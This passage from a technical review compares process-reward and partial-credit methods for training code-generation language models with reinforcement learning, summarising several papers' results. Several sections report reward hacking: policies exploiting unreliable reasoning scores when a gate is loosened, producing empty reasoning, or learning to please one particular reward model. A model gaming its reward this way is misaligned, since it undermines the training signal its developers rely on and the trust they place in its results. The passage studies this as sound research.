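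The result depended heavily on which labelled programs the PRM learned from. Dai and colleagues sorted the programs into those that passed at once, those that failed but had a beginning the policy could finish, and those for which the search found no such beginning. They called the middle group "Revised". They then trained four PRMs on different selections and used each to train Doubao-Lite:

| Programs used to train the PRM | Number of programs | Share of −1 labels | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
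|---|---|---|---|
| All | 838,000 | 44% | 26.9% |
| All except those for problems where no program could be rescued | 630,000 | 24% | 27.8% |
| Only those for problems with mixed results | 485,000 | 28% | 26.9% |
| Only Revised programs | 352,000 | 13% | 29.8% |

The outcome-only run, which used no PRM, had reached 28.2%. Three of the four selections therefore produced a policy that scored lower than one trained without a PRM, even with the length division, neutral comments and small weights.

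Dai and colleagues suggest that the PRM learns little from a problem whose programs all pass or all fail, because it can predict every label from the problem alone, without using the code. Each Revised program contains both good and bad lines, so the PRM has to distinguish between them. This explains the success of the last selection fairly well. It explains less well why the third did so poorly, since that selection had also excluded problems with uniform results. Perhaps its many fully correct and hopeless programs still let the PRM score each program as a whole.

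Doubao-Lite's 29.8% on LiveCodeBench is somewhat inflated because the team chose the best of four selections on the same benchmark. Qwen's gain is less affected because the team used Revised programs with Qwen from the start.

Within a given selection, LiveCodeBench scores rose steadily as the team labelled more programs per problem. A trainer who wants a useful PRM therefore has to generate many labels and discard more than half of them. Hopeless programs waste the most computation, because the search generates all 20 completions for every prefix it checks. The 208,000 programs that the second selection removed averaged about 22 lines, and the published search would have used about 80 completions on each, or more than 16 million in total.

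Policies trained with a PRM did consistently better than those without on responses of more than 100 tokens, but on shorter ones the PRM made no difference or did slight harm. Dai and colleagues describe this as a benefit in "long-horizon" tasks, where an early mistake can affect more of the program before the tests reveal it. Lines in the labelled programs average about 13 tokens, so 100 tokens is roughly eight lines of Python, which is still short by the standards of software agents. For very short programs the PRM can't add much because the test result already covers only a few decisions, and any errors in the PRM's scores interfere with training.

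### PRLCoder: damaging a correct solution

Line labels can also come from programs that already work. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) presents PRLCoder, which takes correct solutions from a dataset and labels every prefix of each one as good. A teacher model (DeepSeek-R1) creates further examples by rewriting a single line or block, either mutating it so that it does something different or refactoring it so that it does the same thing in another way. The system puts the rewritten piece back into the original code and runs the tests. It labels the piece good if the program passes and bad if it fails, then hides everything after that piece, leaving an unfinished program with a label.

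In the correct version of `total`, the teacher might refactor `s = s + i` as `s += i`, which passes, or mutate it to `s = s - i`, which fails. Each label takes one rewrite and one round of tests, while PSGPO uses up to 100 completions per program.

PRLCoder saves work by trying only one ending, but it can therefore reject a line that would be correct with a different ending. Suppose the teacher changes the second line of `total` from `s = 0` to `s = n`. The original loop then adds n a second time, the program returns 9 instead of 6 for n = 3, and PRLCoder labels the line bad. A loop that stops at n − 1 would make the program correct, and PSGPO would label the line good if the policy found such a loop within 20 attempts. PRLCoder's labels favour the structure of the reference solution, much as the similarity terms did in the fixed mixtures, though a rewritten line can still count as good if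 the program works.

Weak tests cause the opposite error, in which a wrong line is labelled correct. In an earlier version of their work, which used MBPP, Ye and colleagues noticed that some wrong mutated lines passed every test, so they had a language model write more test cases before labelling. For the published version they switched to APPS+, an improved edition of APPS.

The team used the labels to train a PRM based on a 2-billion-parameter model, then used that PRM in PPO to train DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Their reward is riskier than PSGPO's because it doesn't guarantee that a correct program scores higher than a wrong one. As the formula is written, the policy receives only the PRM's score for each line and a KL penalty, with no separate term for passing the tests and no division by the number of lines. The team did address comments by instructing the model not to write any.

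They also trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a PRM nor new rollouts. DPO takes pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the pairs are good and bad continuations of the same unfinished program. These are the results on APPS+, as pass@1:

| Training method | All problems | Competition problems |
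|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 30.0% | 6.8% |
| Learned outcome reward | 30.8% | 5.7% |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| StepCoder | 36.1% | 8.6% |
| PRLCoder, PPO with line scores | 35.2% | 8.0% |
| PRLCoder, DPO on lines | 36.7% | 8.4% |
| PRLCoder, DPO on blocks | 38.8% | 11.8% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that process supervision beats outcome supervision because the method in the last row scored 2.7 points higher than StepCoder. But the method that corresponds to PSGPO, in which a trained PRM scores lines during PPO, scored 0.9 points lower than StepCoder. They attribute this to the PRM, which classified only about 75% of its examples correctly. They think unimportant lines made it less accurate and long beginnings made it hard to assign the reward.

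StepCoder is an awkward baseline. Ye and colleagues had no access to its training code, so they copied its score from the original paper. They split APPS+ by the same method, but the split is random, so the test problems may differ. StepCoder also takes into account which parts of the code ran, so it isn't purely outcome-based.

The reason for DPO's success is also unclear. At the line level, DPO beat PPO by 1.5 points, and switching from lines to blocks added another 2.1. Ye and colleagues report no DPO run on pairs of whole programs, one correct and one damaged, so the gain could come from judging single steps, from using DPO, or from learning from code that a much stronger teacher wrote.

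The earlier version offers a better-matched comparison, though on a much smaller scale. Ye and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ and reran the competing methods on their own extended MBPP data. The PRM labelled 84% of the good lines correctly but only 65% of the bad ones. A learned outcome reward led in pass@1 with 20.1%, compared with 18.7% for PRLCoder and 18.5% for PPOCoder. In pass@80, PRLCoder scored 63.8%, PPOCoder 61.9% and the outcome reward 57.9%. The test set has 100 problems, so PRLCoder's lead over PPOCoder in pass@80 is about two problems. These results are some evidence that line scores help a policy keep a wider range of solutions, but little evidence that they raise its chance of success on the first try.

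### The case for self-critique

A more basic objection is that nobody needs to train a line-level scorer when code can be run. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Through Execution* that test results, combined with a model's own criticism of its work, guide the model better than a PRM does. Their method, ORPS, is a search procedure for use after training that uses more computation on each problem and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

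In each round of ORPS, the model writes several candidates, each with a short line of reasoning and a complete program. The system runs the programs on tests, which the model writes itself by default, and measures properties such as speed and complexity. The same model then reads the results, criticises each candidate and scores it. ORPS averages this score with one computed from the measurements and keeps the three best candidates. In the next round, the model improves them or tries a different approach.

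For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained two PRMs to score lines of reasoning. One learned from 13,644 labels that GPT-4o had written. The other learned from 836 steps that three of the researchers had checked by hand, at 12 hours' work each. The comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on LBPP, a set of 162 difficult problems, and gave every method the same number of model calls per problem. REx, the third row, is an earlier method that repeatedly repairs failing code. The figures are pass@1:

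| Method | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on GPT-4o's labels | 44.4% | 37.0% | 35.8% |
| PRM trained on human labels | 40.7% | 38.3% | 42.0% |
| REx | 43.2% | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| ORPS | 48.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% |

At 100 calls, ORPS led the better PRM by 22 points. That lead is hard to attribute to chance, although ORPS scored 59.9% in the paper's main results with the same model and problems. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, ORPS scored 20.6%, compared with 9.9% for the PRM with human labels and 4.9% for the PRM with GPT-4o labels.

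Both PRMs, however, were trained on opinions about reasoning rather than test results. They are therefore not execution-grounded, and the comparison is weak evidence about a scorer like PSGPO's. They were also trained on far less data than PSGPO's PRM for Qwen, which used 165,000 programs averaging 16 lines each, or more than 2.6 million labelled lines.

The ablations suggest that running the code accounts for most of ORPS's advantage. Its score fell from 59.9% to 43.8% without execution results, close to the range of the two PRMs, but only to 55.6% without the reasoning step. Yu and colleagues also had the untrained model score single lines of reasoning, and got 38.3%. They think line-level scoring does badly because the scorer is given only an incomplete thought. PSGPO's labels address this weakness because they record what happened when the policy completed the program.

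Self-critique would also take a lot of compute as a training reward, because the model has to write a new criticism for every candidate, while a PRM like PSGPO's can score all the lines of a program in one pass. Yu and colleagues didn't try it in training, where the model's judgments would also change with its weights.

The objection is more convincing as a warning about optimising against a learned scorer. With GPT-4o's labels, the PRM's result dropped from 44.4% to 35.8% as the search grew from 20 to 100 calls. One likely reason is that a larger search finds more candidates that the PRM wrongly rates highly. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, over millions of rollouts. This is a good reason to keep the test result in the reward and limit the PRM's share, as PSGPO does.

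Execution feedback can also mislead when the tests are weak. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the model must split a list of numbers into as few groups as possible, so that the numbers in each group share a divisor greater than 1. The first program fails some tests, the model criticises it, and the revised program is correct, according to the paper. But the revised program compares each number only with the last one in a group. Given 6, 10 and 15, it puts all three together because 6 and 10 share the divisor 2, and 10 and 15 share 5. The three numbers have no common divisor greater than 1, so the program returns one group when the right answer is two.

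## Rewarding the reasoning only when the code passes

PSGPO and PRLCoder score lines of code, but many models also write out their reasoning before the code, restating the problem, choosing an algorithm and considering special cases. Tests can't run this reasoning, so they check it only indirectly, through the program that follows. Under an outcome-only reward, a sound plan and a lucky guess both earn 1 if their programs pass.

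In *Posterior-GRPO*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring the reasoning with a trained model and adding the score to the reward only when the program passes all its tests. They later published a revised version as *ReCode* (2026). The scoring model never learns from test results, so the method is execution-grounded only because adding the score depends on passing the tests.

### How often good reasoning leads to working code

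To check that reasoning matters for correctness, Fan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write 50 solutions to each of 880 LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each solution's reasoning was sound and whether its code followed that reasoning. This left 33,146 solutions in which code and reasoning agreed:

| Judged reasoning | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
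| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27% |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23% |

The difference is only four points, although with this many solutions, a standard significance test shows that chance is a very unlikely explanation. Problem difficulty may account for some of the difference, since harder problems probably produce both more flawed reasoning and more failures. The judge also makes mistakes, although it agreed with human reviewers on 91 of 100 sampled cases.

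In the table, nearly three quarters of the solutions with flawless reasoning failed, which is a good reason not to reward reasoning on its own. The table also suggests that scoring the reasoning could be useful among passing programs, because the judge considered the reasoning flawed in 62% of them.

### Learning from improved and damaged reasoning

A model that grades reasoning needs examples of good and bad reasoning about the same problem. Fan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to produce them from a collection of 24,000 coding problems. Qwen wrote an initial line of reasoning for a problem, then rewrote it once to improve it and once to make it worse.

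The damaging prompt lists several ways to damage the reasoning, such as misstating a constraint, removing a necessary step, adding an irrelevant detour, stopping early or scrambling the order. The errors are meant to be subtle enough that a person might make them. The improving prompt contains instructions to correct facts, fill gaps and cut redundant steps.

The original reasoning for the earlier `total` function might use a loop over `range(1, n + 1)`, which covers the numbers from 1 to n. A damaged version could use `range(1, n)`, which stops at n - 1, with the false explanation that the loop includes n. An improved version could add a check that the function returns 0 when n is 0.

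The three versions give three training pairs: improved over original, original over damaged, and improved over damaged. The reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, gives each version a score s. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that version a is better than version b:

P(a better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

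A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability assigned to the version labelled better. The model therefore only has to learn which of two texts is better, not what a grade of 0.7 means. Fan and colleagues call this contrastive reasoning-process reward learning. They also trained a model directly on numerical grades from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did worse.

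These pairs take little work to produce, but no program is used to check them. The labels record what the rewriting model was told to do, so an "improved" version counts as better even if it would lead to worse code.

### LCB-RB: a test for the scorer

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark, LCB-RB, to measure whether a reward model can recognise better reasoning. Each pair in the benchmark contains two lines of reasoning about the same LiveCodeBench problem, one that led to a program that passed the tests and one that led to a program that failed them. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o judged the first line of reasoning free of logical flaws and the second flawed, and confirmed that each program followed its reasoning. Only 187 pairs met these conditions.

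Random guessing would get 50% of these pairs right. In the 2025 version, the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 58.3%, the same as GPT-4-Turbo. The same base model scored 51.3% without training and 47.6% after training on numerical grades. The 2026 version raised the best result to 62.6%, or 117 of the 187 pairs. That is clearly better than guessing, but the model still ranks the worse reasoning higher in more than a third of the pairs. Because its scores are this unreliable, it matters a lot how the policy's reward uses them.

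### A group of four

The full reward for a rollout is

R = R_f + R_o + R_o · R_t

where R_f is 1 if the answer has the required format, R_o is 1 if the program passes every test, and R_t is the reasoning score, between 0 and 1. If the program fails, R_o is 0 and the last term disappears.

Consider four rollouts in the right format, two of which pass. GRPO's formula gives these advantages with and without the reasoning score:

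| Rollout | Tests | Reasoning score | Reward without score | Advantage | Reward with gated score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.8 | 2 | +1.00 | 2.8 | +1.35 |
| B | pass | 0.2 | 2 | +1.00 | 2.2 | +0.58 |
| C | fail | 0.9 | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | −0.96 |
| D | fail | 0.1 | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | −0.96 |

The policy now learns more from A than from B. Rollout C has the highest reasoning score in the group, but that score adds nothing to its reward. All tokens in a rollout, including the code tokens, still share one advantage, so the method can favour one line of reasoning over another but can't single out a bad step within a line of reasoning.

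The gate has its largest effect when all four programs pass. Plain GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, but here the reasoning scores still separate the rollouts. In one example from the paper, about recognising perfect squares, reasoning that considered negative numbers scored 0.21 and reasoning that overlooked them scored 0.02. If the reasoning for one of four passing programs scored 0.21 and the reasoning for the others scored 0.02, dividing by the standard deviation would turn this small difference into advantages of +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the rest. Training would then make three correct programs less likely, based on scores from a model that is often wrong about such comparisons.

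If all four programs fail, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, unless a formatting mistake creates a difference, which would teach the policy only about format. The gate therefore leaves an all-fail group as uninformative as before. Dai and colleagues did the opposite in PSGPO, weighting line scores ten times as heavily for failing programs as for passing ones.

### Results against outcome-only GRPO

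Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with and without the reasoning score, using the same problems and eight rollouts for each. Both runs kept the format reward. These are the 2025 results, as pass@1 in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome-only GRPO | With gated reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| MBPP | 83.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
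| MBPP+ | 71.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 41.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Average | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |

The plus signs mark versions with more tests, and BigCodeBench contains tasks that call many software libraries. The paper's 2026 version reports a higher average for the gated method, 58.5%, and the same 54.9% for outcome-only GRPO.

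The reasoning score never lowered a result in this table, but the largest gains come from a small number of problems. The model gave one answer to each problem, and the LiveCodeBench percentages fit a set of 41 easy, 53 medium and 72 hard problems, so the gated run solved four more easy problems and three more medium ones. Variation between training runs could explain differences that small. But the gated run stayed ahead on LiveCodeBench throughout training, which makes a lucky final measurement less likely.

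The two runs solved equally many hard problems. That is what one would expect from a reward that adds nothing until some program passes.

Fan and colleagues also applied the method to another policy, Qwen3-4B, and to mathematics. For mathematics, they reused the reward model trained on coding problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 51.5%, compared with 48.0% for outcome-only GRPO. Accuracy did not change on MATH500, the easiest of the three, and the 6.6-point gain on the AIME 2024 competition amounts to two of its 30 problems.

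### Loosening the gate

Without the gate, the reward would be R_f + R_o + R_t. A failing program still couldn't outscore a passing one, because the reasoning score never exceeds 1. But when every program in a group failed, the reasoning score alone would determine which ones the policy learned to imitate. Fan and colleagues report reward hacking both when they removed the gate and when they replaced it with a softer one.

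The softer gate multiplies the reasoning score by the pass rate. A program that passes nine of ten tests and has a reasoning score of 0.8 would get an extra 0.72, while the strict gate would add nothing. On LiveCodeBench, the softer gate scored lower than the strict one over the first 500 of 1,600 training steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning scores are unreliable when the code is wrong, and that the policy exploits their errors. So capping the rewards of failing programs below those of passing ones may not be enough to prevent reward hacking.

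Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the choice of gate in a related experiment. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, they trained models to write tests that expose a bug in a given program. The policy has to find an input on which the program fails and predict the correct output. It earns one point for each, and a PRM's step scores count only if it does both.

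This PRM is execution-grounded. Its labels come from sampled completions, as in PSGPO, but a step counts as good if the success rate over eight completions is at least 90% of what it was before the step. Gan and colleagues kept an attempt for training only if a second language model agreed with every step label in it. Unlike ReCode, the method gives each reasoning step its own advantage.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy, 25.2% of the generated tests succeeded after outcome-only GRPO and 27.7% after adding the gated step scores. A looser gate, which opened when only part of the task had succeeded, gave 24.0%, worse than using no step scores. When Gan and colleagues removed the gate, they found attempts with empty reasoning. The three success rates differ by 5 to 16 tasks out of 437, but the differences are in the same direction as those in Fan and colleagues' ablations.

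Step-level advantages accounted for part of the gain. When Gan and colleagues replaced each attempt's step scores with their minimum and gave every token the same advantage, the success rate was 26.8%. Also, in their full method, if the policy finds a bug-triggering input but predicts the wrong output, a copy of the policy that is given the right output guides the update.

### VeriGate: the reverse gate, in mathematics

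Rewarding the reasoning only when the final answer is correct can leave much of the training data unused. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model got only wrong answers on 46% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset. *VeriGate* therefore uses a PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong, turning its step scores into advantages much as *DeepSeekMath* does. It uses plain GRPO for groups with both right and wrong answers. Groups in which every answer is right still contribute nothing.

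VeriGate has been tested only on mathematics. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 24.8% with GRPO to 27.8% with VeriGate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark, AMC. Using the PRM's scores in every group lowered the smaller model's average to 21.7%.

VeriGate uses scores on failures differently from the method in which they were found to invite hacking, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. It compares single steps within a group and goes back to rewarding the true outcome as soon as one answer is right. Its PRM was also made for mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues list code generation among the areas where the method still needs testing, so it isn't known whether a reverse gate would help a code policy with its all-fail groups.

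### Reasoning or style

A model trained on rewritten texts might learn to recognise what an improved text looks like rather than judge whether its argument is right. ReCode's reward model scored 99.8% on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a common test for reward models, which seems far too high given its 62.6% on LCB-RB. A likely explanation, from *AceMath* (2024), is that RewardBench pairs correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones written by GPT-4, and the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model can therefore score well by preferring concise text.

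LCB-RB is harder to pass in this way because the same model wrote both items in every pair. The lower score is therefore the better measure of how well the reward model judges reasoning.

The gated policy wrote shorter answers than the outcome-only policy, averaging 324 tokens instead of 427 on easy LiveCodeBench problems and 620 instead of 814 on hard ones, although reasoning scores might be expected to encourage padding. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign of more focused reasoning. The shorter answers are also consistent with a reward model that favors brevity, because the improving prompt included an instruction to cut redundant steps. A run that rewarded passing programs only for being short would help to separate the two explanations.

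The choice of reward model also seems to matter. When Fan and colleagues kept the gate but replaced their reward model with Skywork-Reward, a general one trained on finished solutions, the policy did worse on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 steps. This suggests that training the scorer on reasoning helps, but it does not show that the scorer ignores style. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark designed to expose style bias, found that most reward models did no better than chance on its hardest comparisons because they favoured well-structured answers over correct ones. Fan and colleagues report no RM-Bench result.

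Agrawal and colleagues used another check on mathematics problems that would also suit ReCode. They scored the trained policies' answers with a second PRM that was not used in training. A policy trained directly on the first PRM's scores averaged 0.51 on that PRM but only 0.03 on the second, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies got about equally few of these problems right, so the policy trained directly on PRM scores had mostly learned to score well on one particular PRM.

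## Partial credit for each test passed

A pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests a program passes, so the policy has no process reward model (PRM) to exploit. It isn't strictly a process reward, because it grades only the finished program, though more finely than a pass/fail reward does. But it is the simplest kind of denser feedback from running code, and if such feedback helps in general, it should help here.

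*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) makes the usual argument for partial credit, which is that many failing programs are largely correct and fail only on unusual inputs. Partial credit is also still used for agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), an agent that meets 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, provided it breaks no existing test.

Two papers report conflicting results on partial credit. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 8.8 points over an outcome-only reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairs of training runs, with only the reward differing within each pair, and finds no reliable gain from partial credit.

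### Many easy tests and a few hard ones

VeRPO criticizes the plain pass rate because most tests are easy. It counts a test as easy if over 80% of sampled programs pass it. Before training, easy tests made up more than half of the test suite for 69% of problems in the CodeContests collection, and more than nine tenths for 58%. Tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training. A program can therefore earn a high pass rate from tests that the policy already handles, without making progress on the hard ones.

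To correct for this, VeRPO measures each test's difficulty from the current group of rollouts. If ρ_j is the share of programs in the group that pass test j, the test gets an initial weight of

w_j = exp(−2ρ_j)

A test that no program passes has a weight of 1, and a test that every program passes has a weight of about 0.14. Easy tests can still dominate if there are enough of them, so VeRPO divides each weight by an approximate count of the tests with similar difficulty:

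d_j = Σ_k exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²)

v_j = w_j / d_j

Here σ is half the standard deviation of the tests' pass rates. A test k that is exactly as difficult as test j adds 1 to d_j, while a test of very different difficulty adds almost nothing. A program's reward is the sum of v_j over the tests it passes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the correction with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and ten hard ones, which 20% pass. Both programs in this example fail the full suite:

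| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty weights only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| With the density correction | 0.13 | 0.41 |

With difficulty weights alone, each easy test counts 0.15 and each hard test 0.67. Program A still scores higher because it passes so many easy tests. The correction divides the easy weight by 100 and the hard weight by 10, so the easy tests together count 0.15 and the hard tests together count 0.67.

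GRPO compares each program's reward with the group average, so training can make a program less likely even if its reward is higher than another program's. Suppose there is only one hard test, A and B each pass 90 easy tests, and B also passes the hard one. With difficulty weights alone, B is 0.21 below the average, because the average program passes 95 easy tests. Training would then make B less likely even though it passed the hard test. With the correction, B is 0.53 above the average and A is 0.14 below it.

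### Adding the final result

With the weighted sum alone, passing the last few tests would add very little reward. In the example with ten hard tests, a correct program would earn 0.82, and a program that failed one hard test would earn 0.75. VeRPO therefore adds an outcome reward of 1 for passing every test, multiplied by 0.95 for each attempt the policy used. With a single attempt, the correct program gets 0.82 + 0.95 = 1.77. No failing program can earn more than a correct one, because the correct program also has the highest possible weighted sum.

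VeRPO computes one advantage from the weighted sum and another from the outcome, then adds them. It subtracts the group average from each but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division could inflate small rewards, such as the credit Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried giving code just for running.

VeRPO also works when the policy gets several attempts at a problem and reads the test results after each one. Each attempt has its own weighted sum, while all attempts share the outcome reward. This multi-turn version does reward steps, if a complete program counts as a step.

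Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems, with an average of 104 tests per problem and ten rollouts each. With one attempt per rollout, VeRPO's average pass@1 was 1.26 points higher than that of GRPO with a binary reward. With up to four attempts, the difference was 3.1 points. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the multi-turn score rose from 22.7% to 31.6% with GRPO and to 40.4% with VeRPO.

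The weighted rewards also let training use more of the rollouts. Under the binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups gave no signal, and under VeRPO less than 25% did. Computing the weights added only 0.1 seconds to each training iteration, although a trainer with a binary reward could save time by stopping at the first failed test.

The multi-turn ablations show which parts of VeRPO mattered. The averages below cover five benchmark scores, including Codeforces:

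| Reward | Average pass@1 | Codeforces pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with binary reward | 51.5% | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 51.5% | 33.4% |
| Difficulty weights alone | 51.7% | 35.2% |
| Density-corrected weights alone | 53.7% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's outcome term alone | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Outcome term + pass rate | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Outcome term + difficulty weights | 52.0% | 35.1% |
| Full VeRPO | 55.0% | 40.4% |

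VeRPO's outcome term gives no partial credit, but alone it beat GRPO by about one point on average and by three on Codeforces. That improvement could come from not dividing by the standard deviation, from the bonus for using fewer attempts, or from chance. A fairer estimate of what the weighted tests added on Codeforces is therefore 5.8 points (from 34.7% to 40.4%), rather than the full 8.8-point gain over GRPO.

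Adding the plain pass rate to the outcome term raised the average score by only half a point, and difficulty weights without the density correction lowered the average by half a point. Used alone, the plain pass rate tied the binary baseline on average and beat it on three of the five benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues describe it as worse. Their case for partial credit depends almost entirely on the density correction.

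In a second experiment, with Qwen3-4B, VeRPO beat GRPO by a similar average of 3.5 points. The largest gain was 6.3 points on LiveCodeBench, while the gain on Codeforces was 2.9. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.8 on Codeforces. The average gain therefore seems more trustworthy than the result on any one benchmark.

### Four pairs of runs that differed only in reward

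Li and colleagues used the plain pass rate as the reward, with no outcome term, and gave the policy one attempt per rollout. They trained on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, an interview-practice site, and tested on 403 newer ones. The policies were two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

They used GRPO for all three policies and also trained the DeepSeek model with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO computes advantages as DeepSWE's version of GRPO does, without dividing by the standard deviation. Every run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. Within each pair, the training settings were identical except for the reward.

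| Policy and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Difference | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | +0.3 | 57.6% | 55.6% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | −0.2 | 58.8% | 57.1% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | −2.2 | 59.1% | 56.8% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | −0.1 | 30.5% | 28.8% | −1.7 |

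Pass@1 hardly changed in three of the four comparisons and fell by 2.2 points in the other. Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four. None of these drops is large enough to mean much by itself. In the first comparison, for example, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run missed, but missed eight that the pass-rate run solved. The four comparisons also share their test problems, so they aren't independent. They are weak evidence that partial credit narrows the range of problems a policy can solve, but fairly strong evidence that it brings no large gain.

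The DeepSeek model learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward under GRPO, but the run with the binary reward caught up. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the advantages of partly correct programs while fully correct ones are still rare.

The training problems test the sparsity argument more directly. If partial credit helped the policy start learning on problems where a binary reward gives no signal, the pass-rate run should have solved many problems that the binary run could not. The two GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model had the same result on 3,424 of the 3,521 training problems. Of the other 97, one run solved 52 and the other solved 45.

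Li and colleagues also tried two variants in this setting. The first gave harder tests more weight, using difficulty estimates from three models, and reached 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16. The second used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates, then the binary reward. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as the binary run.

### Passing more tests without getting closer

The pass rate did give denser rewards than the binary version, so a lack of detail doesn't explain the result. The two rewards would have been nearly the same if programs tended to pass either all of their tests or none. But Li and colleagues found that, during training, 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal contained at least three different reward values, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. They then looked at what the policy learned from this extra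 detail.

In one of their examples, a program must replace each cell of a grid with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the cells together and divides the product by each cell in turn. The product becomes so large that the program runs out of time on large grids, but it still passes 84% of the tests. Another program takes the same approach as a correct solution but fails every test because of one logical error.

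Suppose a group of four contains two brute-force programs that pass 80% of the tests and two nearly correct ones that pass 10%. The average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so GRPO's advantages are

(0.8 − 0.45) / 0.35 = +1 for each brute-force program

(0.1 − 0.45) / 0.35 = −1 for each nearly correct program

A binary reward would leave the policy unchanged, whereas the pass rate makes the policy less likely to write the programs that need only a small fix. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares squaring the pass rate with linear and pass-or-fail rewards. Squaring would reduce the rewards here from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.64 and 0.01, but GRPO would still turn them into +1 and −1.

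Adding a fully correct program to the group would only partly solve the problem. The correct program would get an advantage of +1.15, but each brute-force program would still get +0.63 and each nearly correct one −1.20. With a binary reward, the correct program would get +2 and each of the others −0.5.

Li and colleagues tested how often partial credit leads the policy towards a correct program. They took an early version of the policy from a pass-rate run and selected 392 problems on which all 16 of its rollouts failed but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a correct program. For each problem, they made one small GRPO update using the pass rates and measured whether the correct program became more likely. On most problems, the correct program's probability barely changed. When they updated on one rollout at a time, some rollouts made the correct program more likely and others made it less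 likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

For comparison, they added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The probability of the original then rose noticeably under both kinds of reward. This comparison is somewhat generous, since learning from a rewritten copy should make the original more likely. The measurement also covers only one correct program per problem, and the update might have made a different correct program more likely.

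DeepSeek-R1 then compared every failed program with the correct one. Li and colleagues counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small fix would probably repair it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on shortcuts that fit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds, and in 116 of these, just over a third, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

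In 225 of the 392 groups, at least one harmful program got a positive advantage while at least one helpful program got a negative one. That figure depends heavily on the judge. When Li and colleagues varied the judge's instructions and also used GPT-5.4 as a judge, the share of such groups ranged from about 22% to 57%. The share in which the best harmful program passed more tests varied less, from 29% to 37%.

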